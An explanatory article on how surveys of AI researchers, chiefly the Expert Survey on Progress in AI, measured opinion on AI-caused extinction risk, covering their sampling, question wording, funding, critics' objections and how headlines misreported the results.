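# Selection bias and framing in surveys of AI researchers about existential risk

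## What did the surveys ask AI researchers, and what did they answer?

Several groups have surveyed published artificial intelligence (AI) researchers about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future. The best-known series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, led with collaborators in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Each time, the typical respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or 10%. Critics, including some quoted in *Scientific American* in 2024, think these figures reflect who answered and how the questions were framed more than what the field believes.

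Even if the surveys measure researchers' opinions accurately, those opinions may not be good evidence about the risk, because the researchers could be wrong.

The newest round of ESPAI produced the highest answers so far to the survey's most general question about extinction. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. In 2023 the median on the same question was 5%. The median is the middle answer, and the mean is the average, which a few high answers can raise. AI Impacts asked three versions of the question, and across all three, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. A Czech article, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník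 velkých AI laboratoří*, reports the same number of answers and, after rounding, the same mean and median.

For that round AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 responses, about 10%. It then removed responses from people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 to analyse. Portfolio also reports the survey team's caution that the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its names.

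### How the 2023 survey worked

The four surveys are very similar, and the 2023 one is the most fully documented. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes it in the version that the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in October 2025.

ESPAI's organizers began with everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six respected venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. That gave them roughly 21,800 names, and they found email addresses for 20,066. Survey researchers call the list from which a survey draws the people it invites the sampling frame. ESPAI's frame consists of researchers who had recently published technical papers. It leaves out people who build AI systems for companies and never publish, as well as scholars who study AI's effects on society and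 publish elsewhere.

The 2022 survey sampled a narrower group than the 2023 survey. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), it repeated the 2016 survey with almost identical questions and, like that survey, went only to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. AI Impacts contacted a random half of them because it was sharing their addresses with another survey. The broader sample in 2023 could have distorted comparisons with 2022, so Grace and colleagues looked separately at the 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at the two original conferences. This group's opinions were very similar to those of the full sample.

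Before the main mailing for its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts ran a small experiment on payment. It sent an offer of $50 for taking part to 1,003 randomly chosen addresses and an invitation without payment to another 1,003. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, and AI Impacts then offered $50 to everyone, including the group it had first invited without payment. The main invitations went out on 15 October 2023 and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". After several reminders, the survey closed on 24 October. It took a median of about 16 minutes to complete.

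Of the 20,066 addresses, 1,607 failed, leaving 18,459. The survey counted anyone who answered at least one question as a respondent, and 2,778 people did. The response rate was 15%, or just under 14% if the failed addresses are included. Another 492 people opened the survey but answered nothing.

The 85% who did not take the survey are a case of unit nonresponse. When someone takes a survey but skips a question, that is item nonresponse. Either can cause nonresponse bias, the error that arises when people who do not answer hold different opinions from those who do. Item nonresponse was low in 2023. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, and 95% of respondents finished the survey, compared with 73% in 2022. Unit nonresponse leaves far more room for error, and the team compared a sample of nonrespondents with a sample of respondents to see how they differed.

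Many ESPAI results rest on a few hundred answers because the survey software showed most questions to a randomly chosen part of the respondents, not because most respondents skipped them. This let the team ask about more topics than anyone would sit through. For instance, each person saw four of the 39 questions about when AI would manage particular tasks. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts says that most questions went to between 5% and 50% of respondents. Because the selection is random, the people who answer a question should resemble the whole body of respondents, apart from random error, though they may not resemble the people who never took the survey.

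### The four questions that mention extinction

One question went to every respondent, and the software would not let anyone continue without answering it. It concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The definition sets aside tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and it concerns what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. "Assume for the purpose of this question that HLMI will at some point exist," the text begins. Respondents then divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity:

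- extremely good, with rapid growth in human flourishing as the example
- on balance good
- more or less neutral
- on balance bad
- extremely bad, with human extinction as the example

This question mentions extinction only as an example, so a respondent could put a permanent worldwide dictatorship in the same category. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* notes that the question does not ask about extinction specifically. The 2022 survey added questions that do.

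By 2023 there were three of these direct questions, and each respondent saw one. All three ask for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ in what leads up to that outcome, or in how long it has to happen:

- The general question asks about "future AI advances" causing it.
- The loss-of-control question asks about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing it.
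- The 100-year question repeats the general one and adds "within the next 100 years". It was new in 2023.

About half of the respondents were asked the general question, and about a quarter were asked each of the other two. In total, 2,637 people, or 95% of everyone who took the survey, answered one of the three. The 100-year question got 655 answers because only about a quarter of respondents were asked it. AI Impacts thinks some of the criticism comes from misreading that number to mean that three-quarters of respondents declined to discuss extinction.

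The direct questions combine two outcomes: human extinction, and a future in which humanity survives but has no say in anything. A researcher who answers 10% may be thinking mainly of the second and consider extinction much less likely, but the data don't separate the two. The direct questions also drop the assumption that HLMI will exist, so a respondent who doubts that it ever will may give a lower probability for that reason.

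How soon respondents expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) affects how they interpret these questions. Their combined forecast gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Other respondents forecast when every human occupation could be automated, which sounds like nearly the same event, but their combined date in 2024 was 2098.

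### What the respondents answered

The table gives the answers for 2022 and 2023. The means and medians for the direct questions come from the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024), which reports them in full.

| Question | 2022: answers | 2022: median | 2022: mean | 2023: answers | 2023: median | 2023: mean | 2023: share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
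| Five-outcome question, "extremely bad" | 559 | 5% | 14% | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| General question | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss-of-control question | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 100-year question | not asked | – | – | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Answers to the two direct questions asked in both years hardly changed, although ChatGPT and a great deal of public argument about AI risk had arrived in between. The general question had only 149 answers in 2022, so its mean has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an average) of about 1.8 percentage points, much more than the difference between 15.7% and 16.2%. On the five-outcome question, the share of respondents giving at least 10% to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%, a larger drop than chance would readily produce with samples of this size. These results don't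 support the claim that researchers grew more worried between 2022 and 2023.

Only the five-outcome question allows a comparison with 2016. Grace and colleagues report that the median for extremely bad outcomes was also 5% that year. The median for extremely good outcomes fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in both 2022 and 2023.

### How a median of 5% fits with a mean of 16%

In 2023, the median answer to the general question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Both figures are correct, because a few high answers can raise the mean without changing the median. Suppose seven researchers answer 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 15%, 20% and 69%. The median is the middle answer, 5%, and the mean is 16%. If the highest answer were 20% instead of 69%, the mean would fall to 9% and the median would still be 5%.

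The real answers are skewed in the same way. In 2023 the median answer to the general question was 5%, so answers could be at most five points below it but up to 95 points above it. The middle half of the answers spanned 19 points. Since the 25th percentile must be between 0% and 5%, the 75th is between 19% and 24%, which means at least a quarter of respondents gave 19% or more. The 2024 answers were similarly spread out. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, puts the 25th percentile at 1%, the median at 10% and the 75th percentile at 25%, with some answers as high as 100%. He takes this spread as a sign that the field cannot agree on anything, which is a fair description.

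The median is the better guide to what a typical respondent thinks. The mean depends on the size of every estimate, so one answer of 90% adds as much to the total as eighteen answers of 5%. Neither figure is the share of researchers who expect an extremely bad outcome. AI Impacts notes, for example, that a median of 5% does not mean that 5% of researchers expect one.

Each respondent's answers to the five-outcome question had to add up to 100%. In 2023, the mean answers, from extremely good to extremely bad, were 23%, 29%, 21%, 18% and 9%, which add up to 100%. The medians were 10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%, which add up to only 75%. Much of the difference comes from people who gave high probabilities to extremely good or extremely bad outcomes, because their answers raise the means but barely affect the medians.

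When people answer in round numbers, a small shift in their answers can also move the median a long way. Between 2023 and 2024 the median on the general question doubled, from 5% to 10%, but the other figures moved much less. When the three direct questions are pooled and each is weighted by its number of answers, the share of respondents who gave at least 10% rose from about 47% to 51%, and the mean rose from about 16.6% to 18.2%. The small increase in researchers giving 10% or more was enough to move the median. Some of the rise may also be due to chance or a difference in who replied, given that the response rate fell from 15% to 10%.

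### Optimists who still see a risk

In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, and between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Many respondents belonged to both groups. Among the 68%, whom Grace and colleagues call net optimists, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, so about a third of all respondents held both views. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. Across the whole sample, 64% gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

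## What does the Scientific American article object to?

The best-known criticism of ESPAI is *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, a Scientific American article in which the freelance journalist Chris Stokel-Walker collected objections to the 2023 survey. It appeared in late January 2024, a few weeks after Grace and colleagues posted the survey's results. By then, news outlets had run headlines such as Semafor's *Researchers think there’s a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity*.

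He quotes four critics, three of whom AI Impacts had invited to take part in the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, never replied. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took the survey and later regretted it. The fourth critic, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, is a communications researcher and journalist who studies how effective altruists promote concern about AI. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and many of its members rank AI among the main threats to humanity.

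The headline is stronger than the text. It says the survey "exaggerates" the risks, but the line beneath it says only that the survey "may have been biased". "Exaggerates" could also mean either that the figures are higher than what AI researchers believe or that they are higher than the real danger. To show the first, a critic would need the opinions of people who didn't answer, or answers to the same question in different words, and to show the second, an independent estimate of the risk. Stokel-Walker offers neither kind of evidence and relies on the testimony of four informed people. Such testimony is a good way to find out how a survey might go wrong, but it can't show how far off the 5% median is, or in which direction.

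The critics' objections are about quite different things:

| Objection | Who makes it | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| The survey leaves out conferences on AI ethics | Mitchell | Who answered |
| Busy senior researchers don't reply | Mitchell | Who answered |
| The questions take an existential-risk perspective and assume that HLMI will exist | Dietterich | Wording |
| The questions give no mechanism, and are unclear about capabilities and dates | Van Erven | Wording |
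| Respondents guess, and nobody asks them for a careful risk analysis | Dietterich | Worth of the exercise |
| Talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms | Van Erven | Worth of the exercise |
| Effective altruist funders may have influenced the survey | Unnamed researchers | Mainly wording, possibly also who answered |

### Who answered

AI Impacts had added venues in 2023 partly to answer criticism that its earlier samples were too small to represent the field. Mitchell correctly pointed out that the list still lacked FAccT and AIES, two conferences on the ethics and social effects of AI. The effect of this omission on the results depends on how differently the people who publish there would answer.

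Mitchell's other objection was based on her own experience. She generally ignores emails from strangers asking her to do more work, and she suspected that surveys like this one attract junior people and people who are keen to be heard. Grace and colleagues found some support for her suspicion about junior people when they compared public information on samples of respondents and nonrespondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average. Mitchell worried that the survey loses some of the field's wisdom, but she did not claim that senior researchers are less concerned about extinction. Their lower response rate inflates the survey's figures only if they are less concerned.

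Dietterich's refusal shows more clearly how nonresponse bias can arise, because he declined over an opinion about the subject of the survey. If many people with similar views did the same, the remaining answers would be too high. AI Impacts has little direct evidence on how common this is. In 2024 it gave nonrespondents a link for explaining why they hadn't taken part, and it reports that two of the twelve people who used it wanted to keep such research from leading to campaigns to slow AI progress or drawing attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Twelve volunteers out of many thousands of nonrespondents are far too few for an estimate, but their answers confirm that some people stay away for reasons like Dietterich's.

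### What the questions take for granted

Dietterich told Scientific American that many questions came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". In particular, some required respondents to assume that HLMI will one day exist, which not every AI researcher accepts. Of the four questions that mention extinction, only the five-outcome question requires this assumption. The medians for the other three were at least as high, so the assumption alone can't explain the 5% figure.

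Dietterich also argued that almost any answer to the questions that assume HLMI could be used to support alarming conclusions. That goes too far, because a median of zero would have been reassuring. Grace gives this as one of her reasons for asking. She writes in her FAQ that people had often assumed nobody working in AI was worried about existential risk, and that the public could have taken comfort if that had been true. Dietterich's argument is stronger for answers that are small but above zero. Even a 1% chance of extinction sounds alarming, and a respondent who considers the risk negligible can only err upwards, because the scale stops at 0%.

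The questionnaire covers more than existential risk. Much of it is about when AI will be able to do particular tasks. In another part, 1,345 respondents rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years, and the most worrying were fairly familiar. Grace and colleagues report that 86% thought the spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figure was 79% for large-scale manipulation of public opinion, 73% for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and 71% for worsening economic inequality. Grace adds that half of the respondents were asked about everyday risks like these before the survey mentioned extinction.

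Dietterich objected that the survey focused on how much people should worry, when he wanted careful risk analysis and policies to reduce the relevant risks. The same question illustrates his objection. A respondent might give a scenario a high rating because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both. Any serious risk analysis would have to separate these reasons, but Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't.

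Van Erven objected that the survey encourages "baseless speculation about human extinction without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. He also found the scenarios unclear about what the AI could do and when. These criticisms are fair for the general question, which refers only to "future AI advances", but less fair for the others. HLMI is defined, the 100-year question has a time limit, and the loss-of-control question includes a mechanism, although a very broad one. Still, none of the questions sets out a chain of events that a respondent could assess step by step.

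The missing detail may not push answers up. A sceptical researcher may dismiss a vague danger because nobody has explained how it would come about, and psychologists have found that a detailed story can make an event seem more likely than a bare description does. Van Erven's objection gives a reason to doubt that respondents all had the same thing in mind, but it doesn't show that they would have given lower numbers if they had.

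### Whether guesses are worth collecting

Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyzed the risks carefully, and they weren't asked to justify their predictions. He is surely right, since the typical respondent spent about 16 minutes on the entire questionnaire. He would prefer to fund research that examines each risk and benefit properly.

Grace doesn't disagree with much of this. In her FAQ, published in October 2025, she calls the forecasts rough estimates and writes that more dedicated analysis is often a better response than acting on the exact numbers. She argues that the forecasts are still worth collecting because guessing is unavoidable. In her view, a government deciding whether to rush a technology or regulate it carefully is already guessing about the benefits and harms. Where no trustworthy model exists, she thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often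 better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. She told Scientific American that it matters whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that there should be at least one survey on it.

This defends the survey well as a measure of opinion. But Dietterich questions whether the opinions are accurate, and no improvement to the sample or the wording would settle that.

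### Who paid for the survey

The critics are right about who funded the 2023 survey. Grace and colleagues state that it was Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with close ties to effective altruism. The grant record, Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), gives the amount as $345,000 and the focus area as "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". A list of Open Philanthropy grants also includes general support for AI Impacts, and the grants from 2020 to 2023 total about $1.38 million.

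Other supporters had similar interests. On its donations page, AI Impacts names the Survival and Flourishing Fund as a current funder, and the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Future of Life Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute among past ones. According to the same page, AI Impacts does its work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation in Berkeley known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants for 2026 include $351,000 for AI Impacts from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune was the main source of Open Philanthropy's grants. Grace and colleagues thank about forty people for help with the 2023 research, including Tallinn and Alexander Berger, then Open Philanthropy's chief executive, but don't specify what the help was.

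None of this shows that the money changed the answers, but it could have done so in several ways. Funders choose which surveys exist, so a foundation worried about extinction will produce more figures about extinction than one worried about discrimination. Organisers might word questions or present results to suit whoever pays them. People who recognise an organisation may be more willing to reply if they share its concerns, or may adjust their answers to what they think it wants to hear.

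Grace's reply in the FAQ is mostly about the organisers' motives. She writes that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so they have little reason to try to please a funder. Much of the money raised for the survey also went to respondents, to reduce nonresponse bias. She thinks it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing a bias and end up obliged to create one.

This reasonably answers the charge of deliberate distortion, but the objection doesn't depend on dishonesty. Funders tend to support people who already find the same questions important, and those people can then design a survey in good faith around what interests them. If surveys about existential risk are easy to fund, that is partly because these funders care about existential risk. Grace seemed to accept that she couldn't fully answer the criticism. "I guess I could probably denounce EA or something," she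 told Scientific American. She said she had written what she considers one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct, and that opinions within AI Impacts vary more than people think.

Some features of the survey limit what a funder could have influenced. The team registered its analysis plan before collecting the data and published the questions and anonymised answers, so critics can check the medians. The five-outcome question dates from 2016, seven years before the grant. Influence over the choice of questions is harder to rule out, because outsiders can't check how researchers would have answered questions that the survey left out.

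### Whether the organisers' names attracted worried researchers

The 2023 invitation didn't mention risk, but it named some of the organisers and their affiliations: the University of Oxford, AI Impacts and the University of Bonn. A researcher who knew AI Impacts could have guessed that the survey would ask about risk.

A well-designed experiment suggests that this kind of recognition can matter. In *Support for the Survey Sponsor and Nonresponse Bias* (2012), Groves, Presser and colleagues mailed a questionnaire to people whose level of support for the March of Dimes, an American health charity, they already knew. Some recipients learned that the sponsor was the charity, and others that it was the University of Michigan. The university got more replies. Supporters of the charity were more likely than others to take part, to the same extent under either name. Both samples were therefore biased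 on questions related to support for the charity, but the bias was larger when the charity was named as the sponsor.

The implications for ESPAI are mixed. Putting a university's name on an invitation seems to help, but supporters of a cause can still be overrepresented when the invitation doesn't mention that cause. The effect may also be small. Tourangeau, Presser and Sun (2014) note in *The Impact of Partisan Sponsorship on Political Surveys* that researchers have often found only modest effects from how a survey request is framed, despite a widespread belief that revealing the topic or sponsor causes large biases.

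Another experiment tested whether a sponsor's name affects how people answer once they have started a survey. Leeper and Thorson (2019), in *Should We Worry About Sponsorship-Induced Bias in Online Political Science Surveys?*, compared a university with a marketing firm and found no evidence that the named sponsor affected the quality of responses, including people's tendency to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted. This is mildly reassuring, but neither sponsor was known for strong opinions on the survey's subject, as AI Impacts and MIRI are.

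The only evidence from ESPAI itself is an informal test that Grace ran in 2022. She sent invitations with different combinations of logos and affiliations, using Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI, an Oxford centre that studied existential risk), MIRI, AI Impacts, or no name. AI Impacts reports that every combination of logos had a response rate of 8% to 9%, compared with about 17% after several reminders. Response rates varied more between affiliations, but Grace saw no pattern beyond noise.

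She acknowledges this test's weaknesses. Because she wanted to raise the response rate, she changed other parts of the invitation at the same time, sent very small batches one after another, and concentrated on the versions that seemed to be working. She gives too little attention to the difference between Oxford alone, which had an especially high response rate, and Oxford together with FHI, which had an especially low one. The difference may well be noise, given how small the batches were, but it is also what one would expect if some researchers recognised FHI and were put off by it.

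A more basic problem is that Grace compared response rates, not answers. A MIRI logo could attract worried researchers and put off an equal number of sceptics, leaving the response rate unchanged and the median too high. To test for this, AI Impacts would have to randomly assign the names to large groups and compare the groups' answers to the extinction questions.

Grace has some indirect evidence that few respondents recognise the organisers. In the 2024 survey, four people mentioned her first name in written comments, and two of them indicated that they were familiar with her. Respondents who recognised her had no reason to mention it, so the true number could be much higher. The 2016 survey is more persuasive, because its median for an extremely bad outcome was already 5% when hardly anyone had heard of AI Impacts. Weiss-Blatt told Scientific American that effective altruism's reputation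 was deteriorating and that a backlash was coming. That may be true, but it isn't evidence that the survey's figures are wrong, and she didn't claim that funders had influenced the survey.

### Whether talk of extinction hides present harms

Van Erven called vague ideas about extinction a "smokescreen" that draws attention away from more urgent problems. This objection concerns the survey's effects, so it could be correct even if the survey measured researchers' opinions perfectly. The view was common well before the article. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that the editors of *Nature* had called for an end to talk of a future AI doomsday at a time when AI already posed risks.

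The best test so far is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. They cite the 5% median from ESPAI as one example of the existential-risk narrative. One group read five headlines with short lead texts about AI as an existential threat, a second read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. In the third, they rated all three.

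As intended, the headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first experiment, the rating of AI's capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points on the same scale. It should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. Across all groups in the third experiment, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

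One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After adjustment for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In their larger third experiment, they found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, small enough to be chance. On balance, the experiments count against the idea that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or misinformation.

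But they can't settle van Erven's objection. The participants were members of the public in the United States and Britain, recruited through the website Prolific, and they gave their opinions right after reading a few headlines. Nobody tested legislators, editors or grant-makers, or followed anyone through months of news coverage. Participants also didn't have to choose between risks. They could rate every risk nine out of ten, whereas a foundation has to divide a limited budget. And because the control group read nothing, comparing the other participants with it doesn't measure what may be the most important form of distraction, when a story about extinction replaces one about present harms.

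Hoes has described the finding more cautiously than the paper's title does. In a University of Zurich press release, she said that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and treats the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

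That conclusion doesn't apply to the version of the argument that depends on scarce resources. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) accepts that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks, but argues that more urgent harms should come first, especially as researchers have fewer resources. Testing this argument would require comparing what governments and funders did with what they would have done without the talk of extinction. The events of late 2023 don't settle the question. President Biden's executive order on AI came after months of public argument about extinction, yet it dealt with discrimination, privacy, fraud and jobs. A few days later, the British government held an international summit that concentrated on extreme risks. Either government might have done the same if no one had asked AI researchers about extinction.

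## Do the headlines say what the surveys found?

Scientific American said the survey exaggerated, but people who repeat a survey's results can exaggerate too, and changing the sample or the questions would not stop them. In 2023 several well-known writers claimed that half of all AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction. A critic replied that the question behind the claim had a response rate of only 4%, but both the critic and the writers had misread the survey.

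### Where "half of AI researchers" came from

Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, an American nonprofit that campaigns against harmful uses of technology, made the claim a main argument of a popular talk. He also wrote about it with the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Aza Raskin, another co-founder of the center, in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (2023), an essay in the New York Times. The three asked readers whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who built it gave it a 10% chance of crashing. They wrote that a 2022 survey had questioned over 700 "top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies", and that half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

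Other versions were blunter. BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct* quotes Harris telling an audience that 50% of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that humans "go extinct from our inability to control AI". A month after the New York Times essay, Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, told Time readers twice that half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, compared this to half of all astronomers giving an approaching asteroid the same chance.

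Harris's phrase about "inability to control AI" points to the loss-of-control question, which 162 people answered in 2022, with a median of 10%. A median of 10% means that at least half of the answers were 10% or higher, so "half" is correct for those 162 people. Harari and colleagues made the evidence sound much broader by attaching this result to all 738 people who took the survey. They also left out the words about control, so readers could easily mistake it for a result from the general question, where the median was 5%. AI Impacts had invited authors from two conferences, wherever they worked, so "behind the leading artificial intelligence companies" fits only some of them.

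Tegmark's claim may rest on a question that got more answers. He linked to AI Impacts' results page, whose summary highlights that 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. That figure comes from the five-outcome question, which had 559 answers but can't support a claim about extinction alone.

### The 4% response rate

Sundin (2023) answered Harris and Tegmark in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, published on the website Warp News. He pointed out that AI Impacts had contacted 4,271 people and only 162 of them had answered the loss-of-control question. He called this a response rate of 4% and thought it unreasonable to draw far-reaching conclusions from it. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, recommended the article as "worth reading" (Upcarta, 2023). Sundin recommended *Do half of AI researchers believe … AI will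 kill us all?*, an essay by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (not Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face), who had checked the same claim and wasn't convinced by the survey.

Sundin's arithmetic is right, but 4% isn't a response rate. AI Impacts showed each respondent a random selection of questions, and Grace and colleagues report that over 90% of the people who saw a question answered it. So at most about 180 people saw the loss-of-control question, and nearly all the respondents who didn't answer it were never shown it.

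Suppose all 4,271 researchers had taken the survey and the software had shown this question to 22% of them, roughly the share of actual respondents who answered it. About 940 people would have answered. Sundin's method would then give a response rate of 22%, even though everyone had taken the survey.

| Calculation | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 162 ÷ 4,271 | 4% | Nothing useful, since most of the 4,271 would not have seen the question even if they had taken the survey |
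| 162 ÷ 738 | 22% | Mainly how often the software showed the question |
| 738 ÷ 4,271 | 17% | The share of invited people who answered at least part of the survey |
| 536 ÷ 4,271 | 13% | The share of invited people who finished the survey |

The relevant response rate is about 17%, and even that is slightly too high. In 2022, 73% of respondents finished the survey, and AI Impacts put the extinction questions near the end, just before those about respondents' backgrounds. Some people must have left before reaching the extinction questions, so the effective rate was probably closer to 13%. Either rate allows for substantial nonresponse bias, but much less than a rate of 4% would.

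The small number of answers makes the result less precise. With 162 randomly chosen respondents, a share of 50% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The 2023 survey repeated the question and got 661 answers, which largely removed this problem. Of those respondents, 51% gave at least a 10% chance.

Sundin had better grounds for objecting that authors from two machine learning conferences don't represent all AI researchers, and that Harris and Tegmark had chosen the question with the higher answer. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, had already suggested in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that the medians of 5% and 10% might differ only because different people answered the two questions and the median was close to the dividing line between those two popular answers.

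But Sundin made a mistake much like the one he was criticising. His summary claims that twice as many respondents believed in a good outcome as in a bad one, but this compares the 110 people who gave at least a 50% chance to an extremely good outcome with the 50 who gave at least a 50% chance to an extremely bad one. At least 71% of the 559 people who answered were in neither group. He also left out that 48% of the 559 gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, which is very close to the figure he was trying to debunk.

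### The plane comparison

Sundin also disliked the plane comparison. Nobody in 2023 knew how to build a superintelligent AI, so he thought asking AI researchers about its dangers was like asking the Wright brothers about the safety of a jumbo jet. The original comparison makes the respondents sound better informed than they were. Engineers who have built a plane know its parts and can test them, but the survey asked people to guess about future systems that many of them would not help build.

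The comparison appeared again in September 2026, after a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading AI developers of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe. This version largely avoids Sundin's objection, because the next generation of aircraft doesn't exist yet either.

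It also doesn't rely on a survey. Evan Hubinger, who leads an AI safety team at Anthropic, had put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. A named person's estimate raises no sampling problems, but it can't show what the field as a whole thinks. Axios also listed Hubinger's figure alongside a 25% chance, from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, that things go "really, really badly". That outcome is much vaguer than extinction, so the two numbers aren't estimates of the same thing.

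### Headlines that understated the results

When the 2023 results came out in January 2024, most headlines used the 5% median. Several of the mistakes that followed made researchers sound less worried than they were.

Semafor reported that a majority of researchers "thought there was a 5% chance" of an existential threat. The survey found that 58% considered an extremely bad outcome at least 5% likely. The missing "at least" matters because 38% of respondents gave 10% or more, while only about 20% gave an answer between 5% and 10%.

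Gizmodo's headline, *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, presents the median answer as an estimate the researchers agreed on. The article's first sentence also describes AI becoming "uncontrollable", but the median answer to the loss-of-control question was 10%. The headline of Felton (2024), *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, is accurate but vague. The line beneath it, "Overall, they put the odds at around five percent", again suggests a consensus that didn't exist.

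IT Brew began its article with "Phew" and reported that experts had "only offered an average estimate of 5%". Most people would take "average" to mean the mean, which was 16.2% on the general question. Grace called 5% "totally bad news" when IT Brew asked her whether it was good or bad.

Readers can also mistake a 5% chance for 5% of researchers. That would make concern about extinction look like a fringe opinion, when 47% of those who answered the general question gave at least a 10% chance. BroBible left the 10% out of its headline and wrote that half of researchers believe AI "could" cause extinction. Many readers will probably conclude that half of researchers expect it. Taken literally, though, "half" may be too low, because 75% of respondents in 2022 gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 0% chance.

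A headline can also mislead by treating silence about a risk as lack of concern. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers "Our survey suggests not" because only 3% of respondents mentioned that threat when answering an open question.

### What the organisers contributed

Most of these retellings mention extinction but drop the "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" that the direct questions include. The survey's organisers are partly responsible, because a journalist could easily copy their headings and miss the wording of the questions. On its 2022 results page, AI Impacts gave the two direct questions the headings "Extinction from AI" and "Extinction from human failure to control AI". Grace and colleagues titled the matching part of their journal article "How Likely Is AI to Cause Human Extinction?"

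In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace acknowledges that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead. Some respondents wrote about other dangers in their comments, which she takes as some evidence that literal extinction accounts for only a small part of the probability respondents gave. If she is right, leaving out disempowerment changes the result more than any of the other errors do.

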